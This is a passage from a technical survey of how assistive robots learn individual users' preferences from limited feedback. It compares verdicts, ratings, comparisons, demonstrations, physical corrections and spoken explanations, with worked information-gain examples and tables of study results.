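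In *Coloring Between the Lines* (2025), 60 people used a website to try out a robot that helps people eat. For each of five meals, the robot chose where to hold the plate and utensil, which dip to use, whether to talk, and how the person should signal that they were ready for the next bite. Afterwards, people stated their ideal dip, signal and amount of talking, and looked at images to judge whether the robot would block their view. Only the judgment about the view was a yes/no answer. Each of the others fully specified a preference in a single answer, which probably helped the robot adapt after one meal.

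| Study | What the robot had to learn | Signals per person | People | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candon and colleagues, 2026 | Eight weights | A verdict on every action over ten pizzas | 100 simulated | Weight error of 0.25, or 0.15 with the cook's actions added |
| Candon and colleagues, 2026 | Eight weights | Voluntary presses over three pizzas | 21 real | Weight error of 1.005, or 0.849 with the cook's actions added |
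| Kim and colleagues, 2026 | A reward based on three weights, without knowing the features | 50 good/bad labels (100 in two tasks) | 30 simulated | Too few for a stable model of each user |
| Kharyal and colleagues, 2026 | A reward for reaching or hopping | 100 ratings | 13 real | Beat an earlier rating method, but results varied a lot between people |
| *Coloring Between the Lines*, 2025 | Mealtime settings and what blocks the person's view | Stated choices and yes/no answers after each of five meals | 60 real, online | People preferred its choices from the second meal on |
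| Maroto-Gómez and colleagues, 2024 | A separate score for each of 15 activities | About 89 ratings from 0 to 5 | 8 real | Typical error of 1.36 points |
| Loftin and colleagues, 2015 | One of 192 goals | About 39 presses | Simulated | Found the right goal |

The pizza study with buttons alone is the only row in which real people gave nothing but good/bad feedback, and the robot did not learn their preferences well. The robots that succeeded with real people learned from ratings or stated choices. Everyone judges reaching and hopping in roughly the same way, so the 100 ratings in that study don't measure how long it takes to learn what one person likes.

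Judging by the table, the number of signals also seems to matter less than what the robot knows beforehand. Loftin and colleagues' program needed about five times the minimum of eight presses, but it found the goal because it had a list of all 192 possible goals. In the study by Kim and colleagues, each simulated user had only three weights, which 50 labels should be plenty to learn. But the learner didn't know which three features mattered, so it had to fit a neural network that could score every combination of state and action.

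Ratings may be a poor choice when there are few. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) reports that simulated robots that learned from ratings did noticeably worse when given fewer of them, while performance dropped less for robots that learned from comparisons. Some of the drop with ratings may come from the test itself, because the researchers set the rating scale using the full dataset and then removed part of the data.

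A high total number of ratings can also leave gaps in what a robot learns. The entertainment robot of Maroto-Gómez and colleagues initially assumed that everyone would rate every activity 5. After each rating, it moved its estimate halfway towards the new score, so three ratings of 1 would take it from 5 to 3, 2 and then 1.5. When the robot learned from ratings alone, people did an average of 89 activities and gave about six ratings for each of the 15 available. That should have been enough, yet the typical error was still 1.36 points. In the other group, the robot combined ratings with signs such as whether the person stopped an activity early. People in this group gave only about 71 ratings each, because the robot asked half the time, but the error was 0.77. This is weak evidence, with eight people per group, but more ratings didn't guarantee a better estimate.

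One reason is that the ratings were spread unevenly. The robot kept a separate score for each activity, so a rating for Spanish pop had no effect on its estimate for Latin music. One person in the ratings-only group had scored listening to noise 2 out of 5 before the study and never did that activity with the robot. After more than two hours of interaction, the robot's estimate for noise was still 5.

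## Ways to need fewer reactions

If the entertainment robot had chosen some of its activities to learn what the person liked, it could have tried a noisy activity early, and a single low rating would have started to correct its estimate.

### Choosing what to show

Information gain provides a rule for making this choice. Of all the behaviours available, the robot picks the one whose verdict should reduce its uncertainty most. Li and colleagues used this rule to choose gaits for their exoskeleton, in a form that is easy to calculate:

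information gain = H(verdict) − average H(verdict | preferences)

The first term is the robot's uncertainty about which button the person will press. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the robot already knew the person's preferences. The difference equals the expected fall in uncertainty about the preferences, because the button press and the preferences give the same amount of information about each other.

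In the earlier example, the cook has four equally likely wishes and errs one time in ten. If the arm puts out item A, the probability of a "good" is 0.3, so the first term is 0.88 bits. Even if the wish were known, the cook might still slip, which leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty. The gain is 0.88 − 0.47 = 0.41 bits, as before.

| What the arm puts out | Probability of "good" | Information gain |
|---|---|---|
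| A | 30% | 0.41 bits |
| A and B | 50% | 0.53 bits |
| A, B and C | 70% | 0.41 bits |
| All four | 90% | 0 bits |

The arm should therefore put out two items. If the cook presses "good", the probabilities of A and B rise to 45% each, and those of C and D fall to 5% each. Putting out A and B again would then yield only 0.21 bits, while putting out A alone would yield 0.53. The arm repeats this calculation after every press. Li and colleagues also choose only the next behaviour, because planning the whole sequence in advance would take far too much computation.

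With preference weights, the arm calculates the probability of a "good" for each delivery it could make, under every candidate in its collection of weights. A delivery is informative if that probability is near one under some candidates and near zero under others.

Picking the behaviour with the least predictable verdict can go wrong. If a delivery falls exactly on Ana's threshold, she may press either button at random. Her verdict is then as unpredictable as possible, but the robot learns nothing from it. In the formula, both terms are 1 bit and they cancel. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) describes a similar fault in an older way of choosing comparisons, which sometimes offered people two behaviours they liked equally. Choosing by information gain avoids such pairs, so the questions also tend to be easier to answer.

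### The cost of an informative behaviour

A verdict is most informative when the robot predicts about a 50% chance of "bad", but that is a high failure rate for an assistant. If the arm chooses behaviours the cook is more likely to approve, it needs more button presses to learn the same amount. The table shows how many presses it would take to collect ten bits, assuming the cook never presses the wrong button and the arm can always find a behaviour with the stated chance of approval.

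| Chance of "good" | Bits per press | Presses for ten bits | Of which "bad" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 10 | 5 |
| 80% | 0.72 | 14 | 3 |
| 90% | 0.47 | 21 | 2 |
| 95% | 0.29 | 35 | 2 |

Aiming for 80% approval looks like a reasonable compromise, since it requires four extra presses and prevents two bad deliveries to the cook. Going from 90% to 95% requires 14 more presses and prevents almost no bad deliveries.

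Some behaviours are bad enough to avoid altogether. Li and colleagues asked people in the exoskeleton to label each gait "very bad", "bad", "neutral" or "good", where "very bad" meant that they felt unsafe or never wanted to repeat it. The algorithm considered a gait only if

estimated score + λ × uncertainty > boundary of "very bad"

A positive λ keeps doubtful gaits under consideration, while a negative λ excludes them. In simulation, a negative λ led to fewer very bad gaits without worsening predictions about the remaining gaits.

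The researchers then tested the method on three people without disabilities, using a λ of 0.45. Each person tried 40 gaits and could also say whether a gait was better than the previous one. The algorithm learned from the first 30, which were under 2% of the 1,750 possible gaits. Most of its predictions for the last ten were within one category of the person's label. This is encouraging for so few trials, but with only four categories, it isn't hard to get that close.

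A robot can also show risky behaviours on a screen. *Asking Smarter Questions* did this for comparisons because it would be unsafe for a real arm to make arbitrary movements. The researchers considered a safety filter, but the robot would then show only acceptable behaviour, and rewards learned from such examples tend to overrate behaviour that people would reject. On a screen, however, a cook may not notice that the arm is too loud or too close.

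Informative behaviour can also give people the wrong idea of what the robot has learned. Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey (2021), in *Here's What I've Learned*, describe a robot that knows where to stack the dishes but is unsure how high to carry them. It might learn most by asking a person to choose between two options: carrying the dishes low and stacking them, or carrying them high and not stacking them. Someone who sees this will think the robot is still confused about stacking. Similarly, a cook who has complained about clutter might stop pressing the buttons if the arm crowds the worktop again as a test.

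One method favours questions that are informative but also reflect what the robot has already learned, such as a choice between two ways of carrying the dishes that both end with a proper stack. In an online study, 50 people watched questions chosen only to reveal the robot's knowledge, and could tell which preferences it was unsure about. In simulation, the combined method learned about as quickly as one that considered only information gain.

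The robot can also tell the person what it is unsure about. In a study with 12 people, *Asking Smarter Questions* found that naming the uncertain feature before each comparison improved what the robot learned and reduced people's workload. For a robot with good and bad buttons, this might also help separate complaints about a preference from complaints about clumsiness. But some participants disliked having to focus on one feature, and a person who judges only clutter doesn't tell the robot how much clutter matters compared with the order of the ingredients.

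### Choosing when to ask

A robot can also need less feedback if it asks for it only at certain moments. *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Muraleedharan and Anamika, 2025) presents SPARQ, a method in which the robot asks for feedback when its progress gets worse or has stalled for a set number of steps. The robot can make only a limited number of requests and must wait a while after each one.

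They tested SPARQ on a simulated arm learning to pick up a cube.

| When the arm asked for help | Final success rate | Share of the budget used |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 61% | 0% |
| At every step | 100% | 26.6% |
| At random | 100% | 12.6% |
| When progress stalled or worsened (SPARQ) | 100% | 13.2% |

SPARQ made half as many requests as constant asking, but so did asking at random. Muraleedharan and Anamika attribute this to the task being so simple that help was useful at almost any time. They argue that SPARQ should do better on harder tasks and that it spreads its requests more evenly. But the experiment used only one simulated task, and it gives no evidence that timing requests by progress reduces their number more than asking at random does.

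SPARQ would also need changes before it could learn preferences from "good" or "bad" verdicts. The simulated helper chose the arm's next action, which is much more informative than a verdict, and the arm could measure its own progress by its distance from the cube. But an arm that always brings the sauce too early still finishes the pizza on time, so its task progress won't show that it is failing to learn the person's preference. It would have to detect this from the person's reactions, such as an unexpected run of "bad" presses.

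### Borrowing from other people

If many people use the same kind of robot, some of them probably have similar preferences, and the robot can combine those people's feedback. Kim and colleagues do this with PREC (Preference-based Reward Clustering), a method published in July 2026.

1. PREC first learns to describe movements without using any labels. A neural network called an encoder studies recorded movements from all the users and practises predicting how the robot's state will change after each action. In doing so it learns to summarise each state and action as 128 numbers, which the reward models then use as their input. Mistaken labels can't affect this step.
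2. PREC assigns each user to a group. Every group has its own reward model, which gives a probability that a member would label a movement "good". PREC multiplies the probabilities of all the labels the user actually gave, and picks the group with the highest result.
3. PREC retrains each group's reward model on its members' labels. Labels from everyone else also count, but with only 5% of the weight, which keeps a very small group from fitting its model too closely to a few people. PREC goes through steps 2 and 3 eight times.
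4. PREC trains one policy for each group, using the group's reward model.

Suppose Ana has given ten labels. One group's model assigned each of them a probability of 80%, and another's assigned each 60%. Her labels are (0.8 / 0.6)¹⁰ ≈ 18 times as likely under the first model, so if the two groups were equally likely beforehand, the probability that she belongs to the first is now about 95%. Ten labels are too few to determine eight weights, but they can be enough to choose between two groups, which takes only one bit of information.

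Whoever deploys the robots chooses the number of groups. Kim and colleagues point out that someone has to test every policy for safety before release. In the United States, for example, powered exoskeletons for medical use are regulated devices, and validating a separate policy for each patient would be a heavy burden.

The tests of PREC used 30 simulated users and four simulated walking robots. After PREC received 50 labels from each user, a silhouette score measured how well it had grouped similar users together. The score runs from −1 to 1, and is high when users' true weights are close to those of their own group and far from those of other groups.

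| Method | 2 groups | 3 groups | 5 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random groups | 0.03 | −0.08 | −0.22 |
| Fit a neural network to each user, then group similar users | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| Fit weights to each user with the true features known, then group similar users | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.27 |
| PREC | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.54 |

With two groups, PREC was barely better than the method that was given the true features, but with five it was much better. The other methods estimate each user's preferences before forming groups, and 50 labels give poor estimates. PREC improves the groups and the reward models together, so each user's labels help interpret those of similar users.

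The researchers then measured how well the resulting policies served each user. Users gave 50 labels for two of the robots and 100 for the other two. In some tests, the researchers altered 16% or 28% of the labels to imitate human error. With correct labels, PREC with three or five groups produced higher satisfaction than either a single policy for everyone or a separate policy for each user. This was true for all four robots, both on average and among the worst-off 30%. The pattern largely held with altered labels.

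The advantage of grouping users depends on how many labels each person gives. In a further test with one of the robots, groups did much better than separate models when users gave 10 to 50 labels each. With 500 labels each, separate models gave the highest average satisfaction. When labels were scarce, a single policy for everyone was also among the best for the worst-off users, but it fell behind as the number of labels grew.

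PREC can outperform the alternatives and still do poorly. These users called a movement "good" if it scored above 0.5. For a four-legged robot called Ant, PREC's policies averaged 0.47, and only 0.17 among the worst-off 30%, so those users would have disliked most of what the robot did.

Kim and colleagues did not test PREC with real people or physical robots. Real people would add at least one complication, because some cooks are easy-going and others are strict, whereas the simulated users all had the same cut-off for "good". PREC might then group people partly by how readily they give praise, and could put an easy-going cook who hates clutter with easy-going cooks who don't mind it.

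PREC also cannot recognise someone who fits none of the groups. Suppose one group's model gives each of Ben's 50 labels a probability of 55%, and the other's gives each 50%. Neither predicts his labels much better than a coin toss, but the full set is 1.1⁵⁰ ≈ 117 times as probable under the first model as under the second, so PREC would put him in the first group with 99% confidence. A more cautious system could check how well the chosen group's model predicts his labels and, if it predicts them badly, ask him for enough feedback to build his own model.

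Together, the 30 users in the main tests gave at least 1,500 labels per robot, so the first people to use such a system would still do a lot of labelling. A later user might need only a few presses to find a suitable group, but Kim and colleagues tested only people whose labels had helped form the groups.

### Starting from a good guess

A robot can also need fewer presses if it starts with reasonable expectations about what the person wants. If it gives item A a probability of 70% and each of the other three items 10%, its uncertainty starts at 1.36 bits instead of 2. That 0.64-bit reduction is more than any single press by a cook who errs one time in ten could provide.

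But if the robot starts with a confident wrong guess, it needs more reactions to correct it. When all four items start out equally likely, two "good" presses for item D raise its probability to 96%. If the robot starts with D at 0.1%, it needs five "good" presses to get above 95%, and it may not offer D until the cook has rejected everything else.

Language models can supply guesses about a user's preferences, because their training text includes a great deal about how people cook and tidy. Without information about the particular user, though, they can only guess from what people in general like. *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (Hyk and Saisubramanian, 2026) tested four language models on choosing for a user whose preferences they hadn't been given. The models picked the preferred option 50% of the time in a set of kitchen tasks, 28% in a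 tidying test and 31% when fetching objects. Each test used one invented user, so the figures partly reflect how ordinary that user's tastes were.

Past behaviour can make the guess more personal. In *Inferring the Unspoken*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave models three recordings of a person doing household tasks, then a vague instruction in a new room. Some models planned directly from the recordings, while others first wrote down the preference they had inferred, such as washing fruit before eating it. In a third condition, models received the correct preference. The table shows the average number of steps that need adding, removing or replacing to correct a plan. The results come from a later revision with newer models.

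| How the model got the preference | Placement and handling: GPT-5.5, from text | Placement and handling: Gemini 3.1 Pro, from video | Order of tasks: GPT-5.5, from text | Order of tasks: Gemini 3.1 Pro, from video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planned directly from the recordings | 6.1 | 8.7 | 21.9 | 24.5 |
| Wrote down the preference first | 2.4 | 4.3 | 12.5 | 12.6 |
| Received the correct preference | 0.1 | 0.2 | 9.8 | 10.2 |

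Writing down the preference roughly halved the errors. Xu and colleagues conclude that models have more trouble inferring preferences than acting on them. This is clearly true for preferences about where things go and how to handle them, since the models made almost no errors once they had the right preference. It is less true for preferences about order, where more than 40% of the errors remained even with the right preference. A robot could start from a model's guess at the preference and correct it using "good" and "bad" presses, as long as it doesn't treat the guess as certain.

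*Asking Smarter Questions* shows one way to avoid overconfidence. The robot first estimates the weights from demonstrations. It keeps its estimates for features that the person demonstrated consistently, but for features that the person seems to have neglected, it discards the estimates and treats all weights as equally likely. It also assumes that weights are near zero for features that a language model classifies as irrelevant, such as the distance to an apple when the robot is carrying coffee. Because the robot chooses questions by information gain, it then asks about the neglected features.

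In simulation, this starting point gave results 13% better than the standard method after five comparisons and 11% better after ten. The largest gain in any test was 31%, after four comparisons. But when the robot wrongly inferred that the person had neglected a feature, it discarded a good estimate and began at a disadvantage.

Hyk and Saisubramanian's system, CLIPR, uses a language model to ask about preferences and turn the answers into written rules, such as "always serve drinks cold". In a study with 30 people, it asked up to five questions before making decisions in kitchen scenarios. It chose correctly 84% of the time in familiar kinds of situation. A system that kept the conversation but wrote no rules scored 70%, and one that learned from corrections scored 61%. In unfamiliar situations the three scored 87%, 85% and 81%, and the difference between the first two was not statistically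 significant.

### When to stop asking

The simplest rule is to stop asking for feedback once the robot's behaviour hasn't changed for several rounds. Trinh, Chen and Brown (2024), in *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found this unreliable in simulation. The behaviour may have stayed the same only because the last few pieces of feedback were similar.

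Another rule, which Bıyık proposes, is to stop when even the best question would provide too little information to be worth the person's time. Habibian and colleagues prove that information gain shrinks towards zero if the person's preferences are fixed and the answers always match them, so under those conditions the robot will eventually stop. But before then, it may ask about differences in preferences that don't affect what it should do. Cooks with weights of (1, 2) and (1, 3) would both choose a clear worktop over having the cheese first, so the arm can choose the right delivery without distinguishing between them.

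Trinh and colleagues instead base the decision on how much the person could lose if the robot stopped learning now. They measure this as

regret = (best possible score − robot's score) / (best possible score − average score of random behaviour)

A regret of 0 means the robot is doing as well as possible, and 1 means it is doing no better than chance. The robot calculates its regret under many sets of weights drawn from its posterior. It stops when it is 95% confident that its regret is below a chosen limit, such as 0.3.

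Suppose the arm is inferring whether Ana or Ben is cooking, and plans to keep making the clear delivery. If the cook is Ana, its regret is 0. If the cook is Ben, his best delivery scores 2.2, the clear delivery scores 0.9 and the three deliveries average 1.1, so its regret is 1.3 / 1.1 ≈ 1.2, which is worse than chance. The arm therefore needs a 95% probability that the cook is Ana. Starting from even odds, one "good" raises the probability to 73%, two to 88% and three to 95%, so the arm can stop collecting reactions after three.

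Eleven people tested the regret rule by giving demonstrations in two simple simulated tasks. Under this rule, the robot stopped after demonstrations covering 22% of the possible situations in one task and 25% in the other. The rule that waited for stable behaviour needed 45% and 69%, and a third rule, which checked the robot's choices against demonstrations it had set aside, needed 64% and 60%. People rated the regret rule's results slightly higher, but the differences were not statistically significant.

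The same rule should work with good and bad presses, because it needs only a posterior over preferences, but it is no more reliable than that posterior. After five approvals, the arm that misunderstood easy-going Ana assigned 97% probability to working for Ben, so under this rule it would have stopped asking.

A robot can reduce this risk by continuing to check its performance after it stops asking. CLIPR uses a language model to decide when to stop. It then tracks how often people accept its decisions, and may ask again if its accuracy falls unusually far below its past average. It adopts new rules only if they do at least as well as the current ones on the decisions made since the last check. When a simulated user deliberately gave misleading answers, this test blocked 25 of 33 proposed changes.

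This saves people from further questions, but CLIPR still needs them to react to each decision by accepting it or naming the right one. With only a "bad" button, the robot could check that its new rules avoid the rejected choice, but not that they lead to the right one. Hyk and Saisubramanian also assume that preferences stay the same. If a cook goes on a diet, rules that suit the diet may do worse on earlier decisions, so CLIPR could reject them.

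## What comparisons, demonstrations, corrections and language add

When a person presses "bad", the robot still doesn't know what they would have liked instead, however cleverly it chose what to show. People can often provide that information by choosing between two behaviours, showing the robot what to do, changing what it is doing or explaining what is wrong. All of these take more effort than pressing a button, and they differ a lot in how much the robot learns from them.

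The cook with four equally likely wishes, who slips one time in ten, gives a rough idea of the differences.

| What the cook does | Information gain |
|---|---|
| Presses "good" or "bad" for item A | 0.41 bits |
| Chooses between A and B | 0.27 bits |
| Chooses between A and B, or answers "about equal" | 0.95 bits |
| Takes the item they want | 1.37 bits |

### Choosing between two behaviours

A comparison is a one-bit answer, like a verdict, but in this example the robot learns less from it. When the arm offers A against B, half the time the cook wants C or D. If people choose at random between two things they don't want, those answers carry no information, and the comparison provides only half of the 0.53 bits that a well-balanced question could. The arm could get the full 0.53 bits by offering a tray with A and B against a tray with C and D.

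The robot could also let people decline to choose. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* adds an "About Equal" answer, which reduced the number of wrong answers in simulation. The table's figure of 0.95 bits applies if the cook answers "about equal" when neither item is right, and if mistakes are split evenly between the other two answers.

Robots usually interpret comparisons with the Bradley-Terry model, which is the Boltzmann model with two options:

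P(A preferred to B) = exp(β · r(A)) / (exp(β · r(A)) + exp(β · r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β · (r(A) − r(B))))

With a linear reward, the difference in scores is w · (φ(A) − φ(B)), so only the differences between the two options' features matter. The delivery with cheese first and a crowded worktop has features (1, 0.2), and the one with sauce first and a clear worktop has (0, 0.9). The difference is (1, −0.7), so someone who never makes a mistake will pick the first delivery if w₁ is more than 0.7w₂ and the second if it is less.

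On a graph with w₁ on one axis and w₂ on the other, w₁ = 0.7w₂ is a straight line through the origin. Ana's weights, (1, 2), lie on one side of it and Ben's, (2, 1), on the other. The answer shows which side the cook is on, and the next comparison cuts the remaining region with another line. With eight features, each cut is a flat boundary in eight dimensions. People sometimes slip, so an answer is never conclusive. At β = 1, Ana picks the clear delivery 60% of the time and Ben 21%, so that choice makes it 74% likely that Ana is cooking, compared with 73% after a "good" for the clear delivery.

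Comparisons are therefore not much more informative than verdicts. Their main advantage is that the person's threshold for saying "good" cancels out of the formula. Ana approved of both deliveries, and a robot that misread "good" concluded from her approval of the crowded one that it was working for Ben. In a comparison, she would still pick the clear delivery more often than not, however low her standards. Comparisons also help when a robot is so bad that every delivery gets a "bad". The verdicts are then so predictable that they carry almost no information, but a choice between two poor deliveries still shows which way to improve.

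Ranking is one of several ways to get more than one bit from the same viewing. Someone who ranks three behaviours from best to worst gives one of six possible answers, or up to 2.6 bits. The usual model treats the ranking as choosing the best of the three, then the better of the remaining two. Palan, Landolfi and colleagues found in simulation that ranking three behaviours taught a robot as much as picking a favourite from five (*Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, 2019).

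A person can also indicate how much better one behaviour is. Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021) replaced the choice between two behaviours with a slider from −1 to 1 in *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*. They assume that the slider's position is proportional to the difference in scores, until the difference is large enough for the person to push it all the way. Suppose Ana pushes it all the way only for the largest difference among her three deliveries, 1.8 − 0.4 = 1.4. The clear delivery beats the crowded one by 0.4, so she moves the slider 0.4 / 1.4, or 29%, of the way towards it. Ben moves it 65% of the way in the other direction. Without noise, a position short of the end narrows the possible weights to those on a boundary, whereas a choice narrows them only to one side of a boundary. But the robot also has to estimate how large a difference makes each person push the slider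 all the way.

In simulated driving with ten features, the alignment between the learned and true weights after 20 questions was 0.86 with the slider and 0.77 with ordinary choices (1 would be perfect). With random questions, the slider reached 0.75, nearly as high as ordinary choices with carefully selected questions. Wilde and colleagues also ran two studies, with 18 and 14 people, in which a Fetch robot served drinks. After ten questions, the slider model predicted people's later slider answers better than the choice model did. Yet people did not rate the resulting behaviour significantly higher, and they found choosing slightly easier than using the slider.

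Informative comparisons can also be discouraging. Dennler, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Improving through Interaction*, point out that a robot learns most from comparing behaviours that score the same under its current estimate. As the estimate improves, the person also scores these behaviours about equally, and the scores can all be close to zero, so the person sees one mediocre option after another even though the robot is learning. Their method instead takes behaviours from around the region the person has ranked highly and picks ones different enough to tell apart. Users who taught an arm to hand over objects, and a small social robot to make gestures, preferred this method to those that pursued only information or only improvement.

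### Combining verdicts and comparisons

Verdicts and comparisons can achieve more together than either can alone. With verdicts alone, the arm may need 99 tries to find the one speed out of 100 that the cook likes. But if the cook's liking falls off steadily on either side of that speed, the arm can find it in seven comparisons. It first asks whether setting 50 or 51 is better, which shows which half contains the ideal, then repeats this within that half. It still needs a verdict to learn whether the speeds next to the ideal are acceptable.

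Kane, Lovett and colleagues (2017), in *Active classification with comparison queries*, prove a more general result. Their learner has a collection of n behaviours and wants to know which ones a person would approve of. The person approves if a weighted sum of the features reaches a threshold, and never makes a mistake. With two features, a learner that can ask only for verdicts may have to ask about essentially all n behaviours in the worst case. If it can also ask which of two behaviours the person likes more, the number of questions grows only like log n. (The speed example fits this case, with the speed and its square as the two features.)

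Their algorithm works in rounds:

1. It takes 30 behaviours at random and asks for a verdict on each.
2. It uses up to 30 comparisons to find the approved behaviour and the rejected behaviour that are closest to the person's threshold.
3. From these two and their neighbours, it works out two wedge-shaped regions, one in which the person must approve of everything and one in which the person must reject everything.
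4. It sets aside all the behaviours in those regions and repeats the process with the rest.

Each round has at least an even chance of settling half of the remaining behaviours. For a million behaviours, this means about 40 rounds on average, or 2,400 questions. For a thousand behaviours, it means about 20 rounds and 1,200 questions, which is more than asking about each behaviour once. The theorem guarantees far fewer questions only when the robot has very many behaviours to choose from. A later paper, *Bounded Memory Active Learning through Enriched Queries* (2021), shows that with two features the learner also needs to remember only a fixed number of behaviours.

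With three or more features, the result needs extra conditions. Kane and colleagues construct collections in which different people approve of different behaviours but rank all of them in the same order. Comparisons are useless there, and the learner again has to ask about nearly everything. The saving returns if it takes only a few digits to write down each behaviour's features, or if no behaviour lies too close to the person's threshold. In the second case the number of questions grows roughly like

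d · log(ρ / γ) · log n

where d is the number of features, ρ is the size of the largest list of features and γ is the gap around the threshold. The condition on digits is easy to meet, since features such as "cheese before sauce" have only two values. With 20 features of this kind there are about a million possible behaviours, and the number of questions grows like 20², or 400, leaving out constants and logarithms.

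The assumption that people never make mistakes is harder to accept. The algorithm depends on finding the behaviours nearest the threshold, so the person often has to compare two they like almost equally. People are least reliable when the options are this close. Kane and colleagues leave noisy comparisons to future work.

### Showing the robot what to do

A demonstration is a choice from everything the robot could have done. In the four-item example, the cook takes the item they want. If slips are spread evenly over the other three items, the robot's uncertainty drops from 2 bits to 0.63. This gain of 1.37 bits is over three times what it learns from a verdict on A, and the advantage grows with the number of possibilities. With 20 possible wishes, taking the item provides 3.43 bits, while a verdict on one item provides 0.12, about a thirtieth as much.

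When someone demonstrates a whole trajectory, the robot usually interprets it with the Boltzmann model, so how much it learns depends heavily on β, which represents how reliably the person's choices are assumed to reflect their preferences. Picking up a jar by hand is easy, but someone steering a robot arm from a keyboard may produce a trajectory they would never have chosen. If β is set high, the robot will treat every wobble as a preference.

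A robot can learn the wrong preference even from a skilled demonstration, because people don't always want a robot to act as they do. Palan and colleagues cite earlier research in which people wanted an autonomous car to drive less aggressively than they did. A cook who slams containers down in a hurry may still want the robot arm to be gentle.

Palan and colleagues' method, DemPref, uses demonstrations to estimate the weights roughly and comparisons to refine the estimate. In simulation, one demonstration followed by ten comparisons was as accurate as 30 comparisons alone for driving, 35 for landing a spacecraft and 20 for reaching with a robot arm. For the arm, which is hard to steer well, starting with three demonstrations gave worse results than starting with one.

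*Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, the later journal version, proves that collecting demonstrations first yields at least as much information as collecting them last. A demonstration is equally informative whenever the person gives it, but an early one helps the robot choose better questions. The same argument should apply to a robot that chooses which behaviours a person will judge "good" or "bad".

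Palan and colleagues tested DemPref with 15 people and a real Fetch robot. The robot had to reach for a goal while avoiding a block and keeping its arm low. Each person taught it twice, once with five demonstrations and once with one demonstration and 15 comparisons. The researchers chose these amounts because they had given similar accuracy with a simulated teacher. They then showed people how the robot behaved in a slightly different layout.

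People significantly preferred DemPref, both for how well the robot did the task and as a system to use again (p = 0.02 for each). Many of them had struggled to steer the arm. The robot that learned only from demonstrations often didn't try to reach the goal, because it had given too much weight to avoiding the block, which was closer in one of the new layouts.

But people did not rate DemPref as significantly easier to use. The robot took about 45 seconds to generate each comparison, so people waited around 11 minutes for 15 of them, and several complained. One also found it hard to tell what a comparison was about. The study had no condition with comparisons alone, and the researchers told everyone what the robot should do. It therefore shows that people can convey an assigned goal better with demonstrations and comparisons together than with demonstrations alone, but it did not test how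 well they convey their own preferences.

### Changing what the robot is doing

If Ana pushes the arm onto a different path, she shows the robot a path she prefers, which she can't do by pressing "bad". The robot can treat the corrected trajectory as preferred to the one it had planned and use the Bradley-Terry formula as before.

Suppose the arm is about to bring the cheese first and crowd the worktop, which gives the features (1, 0.2). Ana stops it and has it clear one container away before bringing the next, which changes the features to (1, 0.9). Only the clutter feature has changed, so the robot learns that w₂ is positive. If she had only pressed "bad", the robot wouldn't know whether she objected to the clutter or to the cheese coming first. But if her correction also puts the sauce first, giving (0, 0.9), two features have changed, and the robot can't tell whether she wanted both changes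 or only tolerated one of them.

Physical corrections nearly always change more than the person intended. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026) gives the example of someone who drags a robot arm away from a laptop. The push also moves the arm away from the table edge, lengthens its path and changes its posture, and any of these could be the reason for the push. One earlier remedy is to update only the weight of the feature that changed most.

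Ngui and colleagues suggest moving the laptop. The robot repeats the same motion while the person rearranges the scene until the motion is acceptable, so only the moved object can explain why it became acceptable. They tested this in a scene where a cup stood next to the laptop but only the laptop mattered. One of their models could learn this from changes to the scene, but none could from corrections to the arm. However, the researchers produced all the corrections themselves, and it isn't clear how often a busy cook would rather move objects than push the arm.

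The timing of a correction is also informative. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) used 876 corrections from 120 people to compare the evidence in the corrected trajectory, which the person presumably preferred to the robot's plan, with the evidence in the robot's behaviour before the person stepped in. Wang and Fitzgerald tried assuming either that the person saw this behaviour as getting steadily worse, or that they saw it improve up to some point and then get worse. Either assumption turns the moments before the correction into many small comparisons.

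The corrected trajectories were particularly useful for identifying which of about 2,500 candidate locations the person wanted the robot to reach. The moments before the correction were useful for predicting when someone would step in. A model that combined the two did well on both tests, including with people whose data was not used to train it. A press of "bad" also happens at a specific time, so a robot could use the moments before it in the same way, although Wang and Fitzgerald tested only corrections.

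### Explaining in words

A few words can convey which feature matters and in which direction. If a robot has eight features, "less clutter, please" picks one of 16 combinations of feature and direction, which is up to four bits of information. *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback* (2024) describes a robot that learns from such comparative remarks. It represents sentences and trajectories in the same mathematical space, so a remark can guide a change in the trajectory. In studies with people, participants rated this method 23.9% higher on average than learning from comparisons, and it took 11.3% less time.

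Words can also resolve the ambiguity of a push. In a robot-arm task, *QuickLAP* (2025) reports that the error in the learned weights fell from 0.102 with physical corrections alone to 0.044 when people also said what they meant. Updating the weights from the words alone gave an error of 0.043. However, the language model that interpreted the words also received a description of the push, so this result doesn't show that the push is unnecessary.

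Even very limited speech can be useful. In *Pack It My Way*, 12 people corrected where a robot had packed an object, through a human expert who steered the arm or a voice agent that recognised a fixed set of phrases, such as "pack them tightly". The robot system stored each correction as a direction and distance from another object, so it could reapply the correction after the objects moved. The voice agent's results were comparable to the expert's for two of the three kinds of preference, although people gave the agent shorter, less detailed instructions. More people considered the expert reliable.

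Other work uses language to break a judgement into parts. Torne and colleagues describe a robot that has to move toast onto a plate. In one attempt it picks up the toast with its gripper, which is unhygienic, and in another it uses the spatula but drops the toast. It is hard to choose the better attempt overall, and easy to choose the more hygienic one. In their method, Freeform Preference Learning, people name whatever qualities they care about and compare the two attempts on each. A single reward model learns from all the answers. It takes the name of a quality as an input and uses the Bradley-Terry formula for each one:

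P(A beats B on quality q) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A, q) − r(B, q))))

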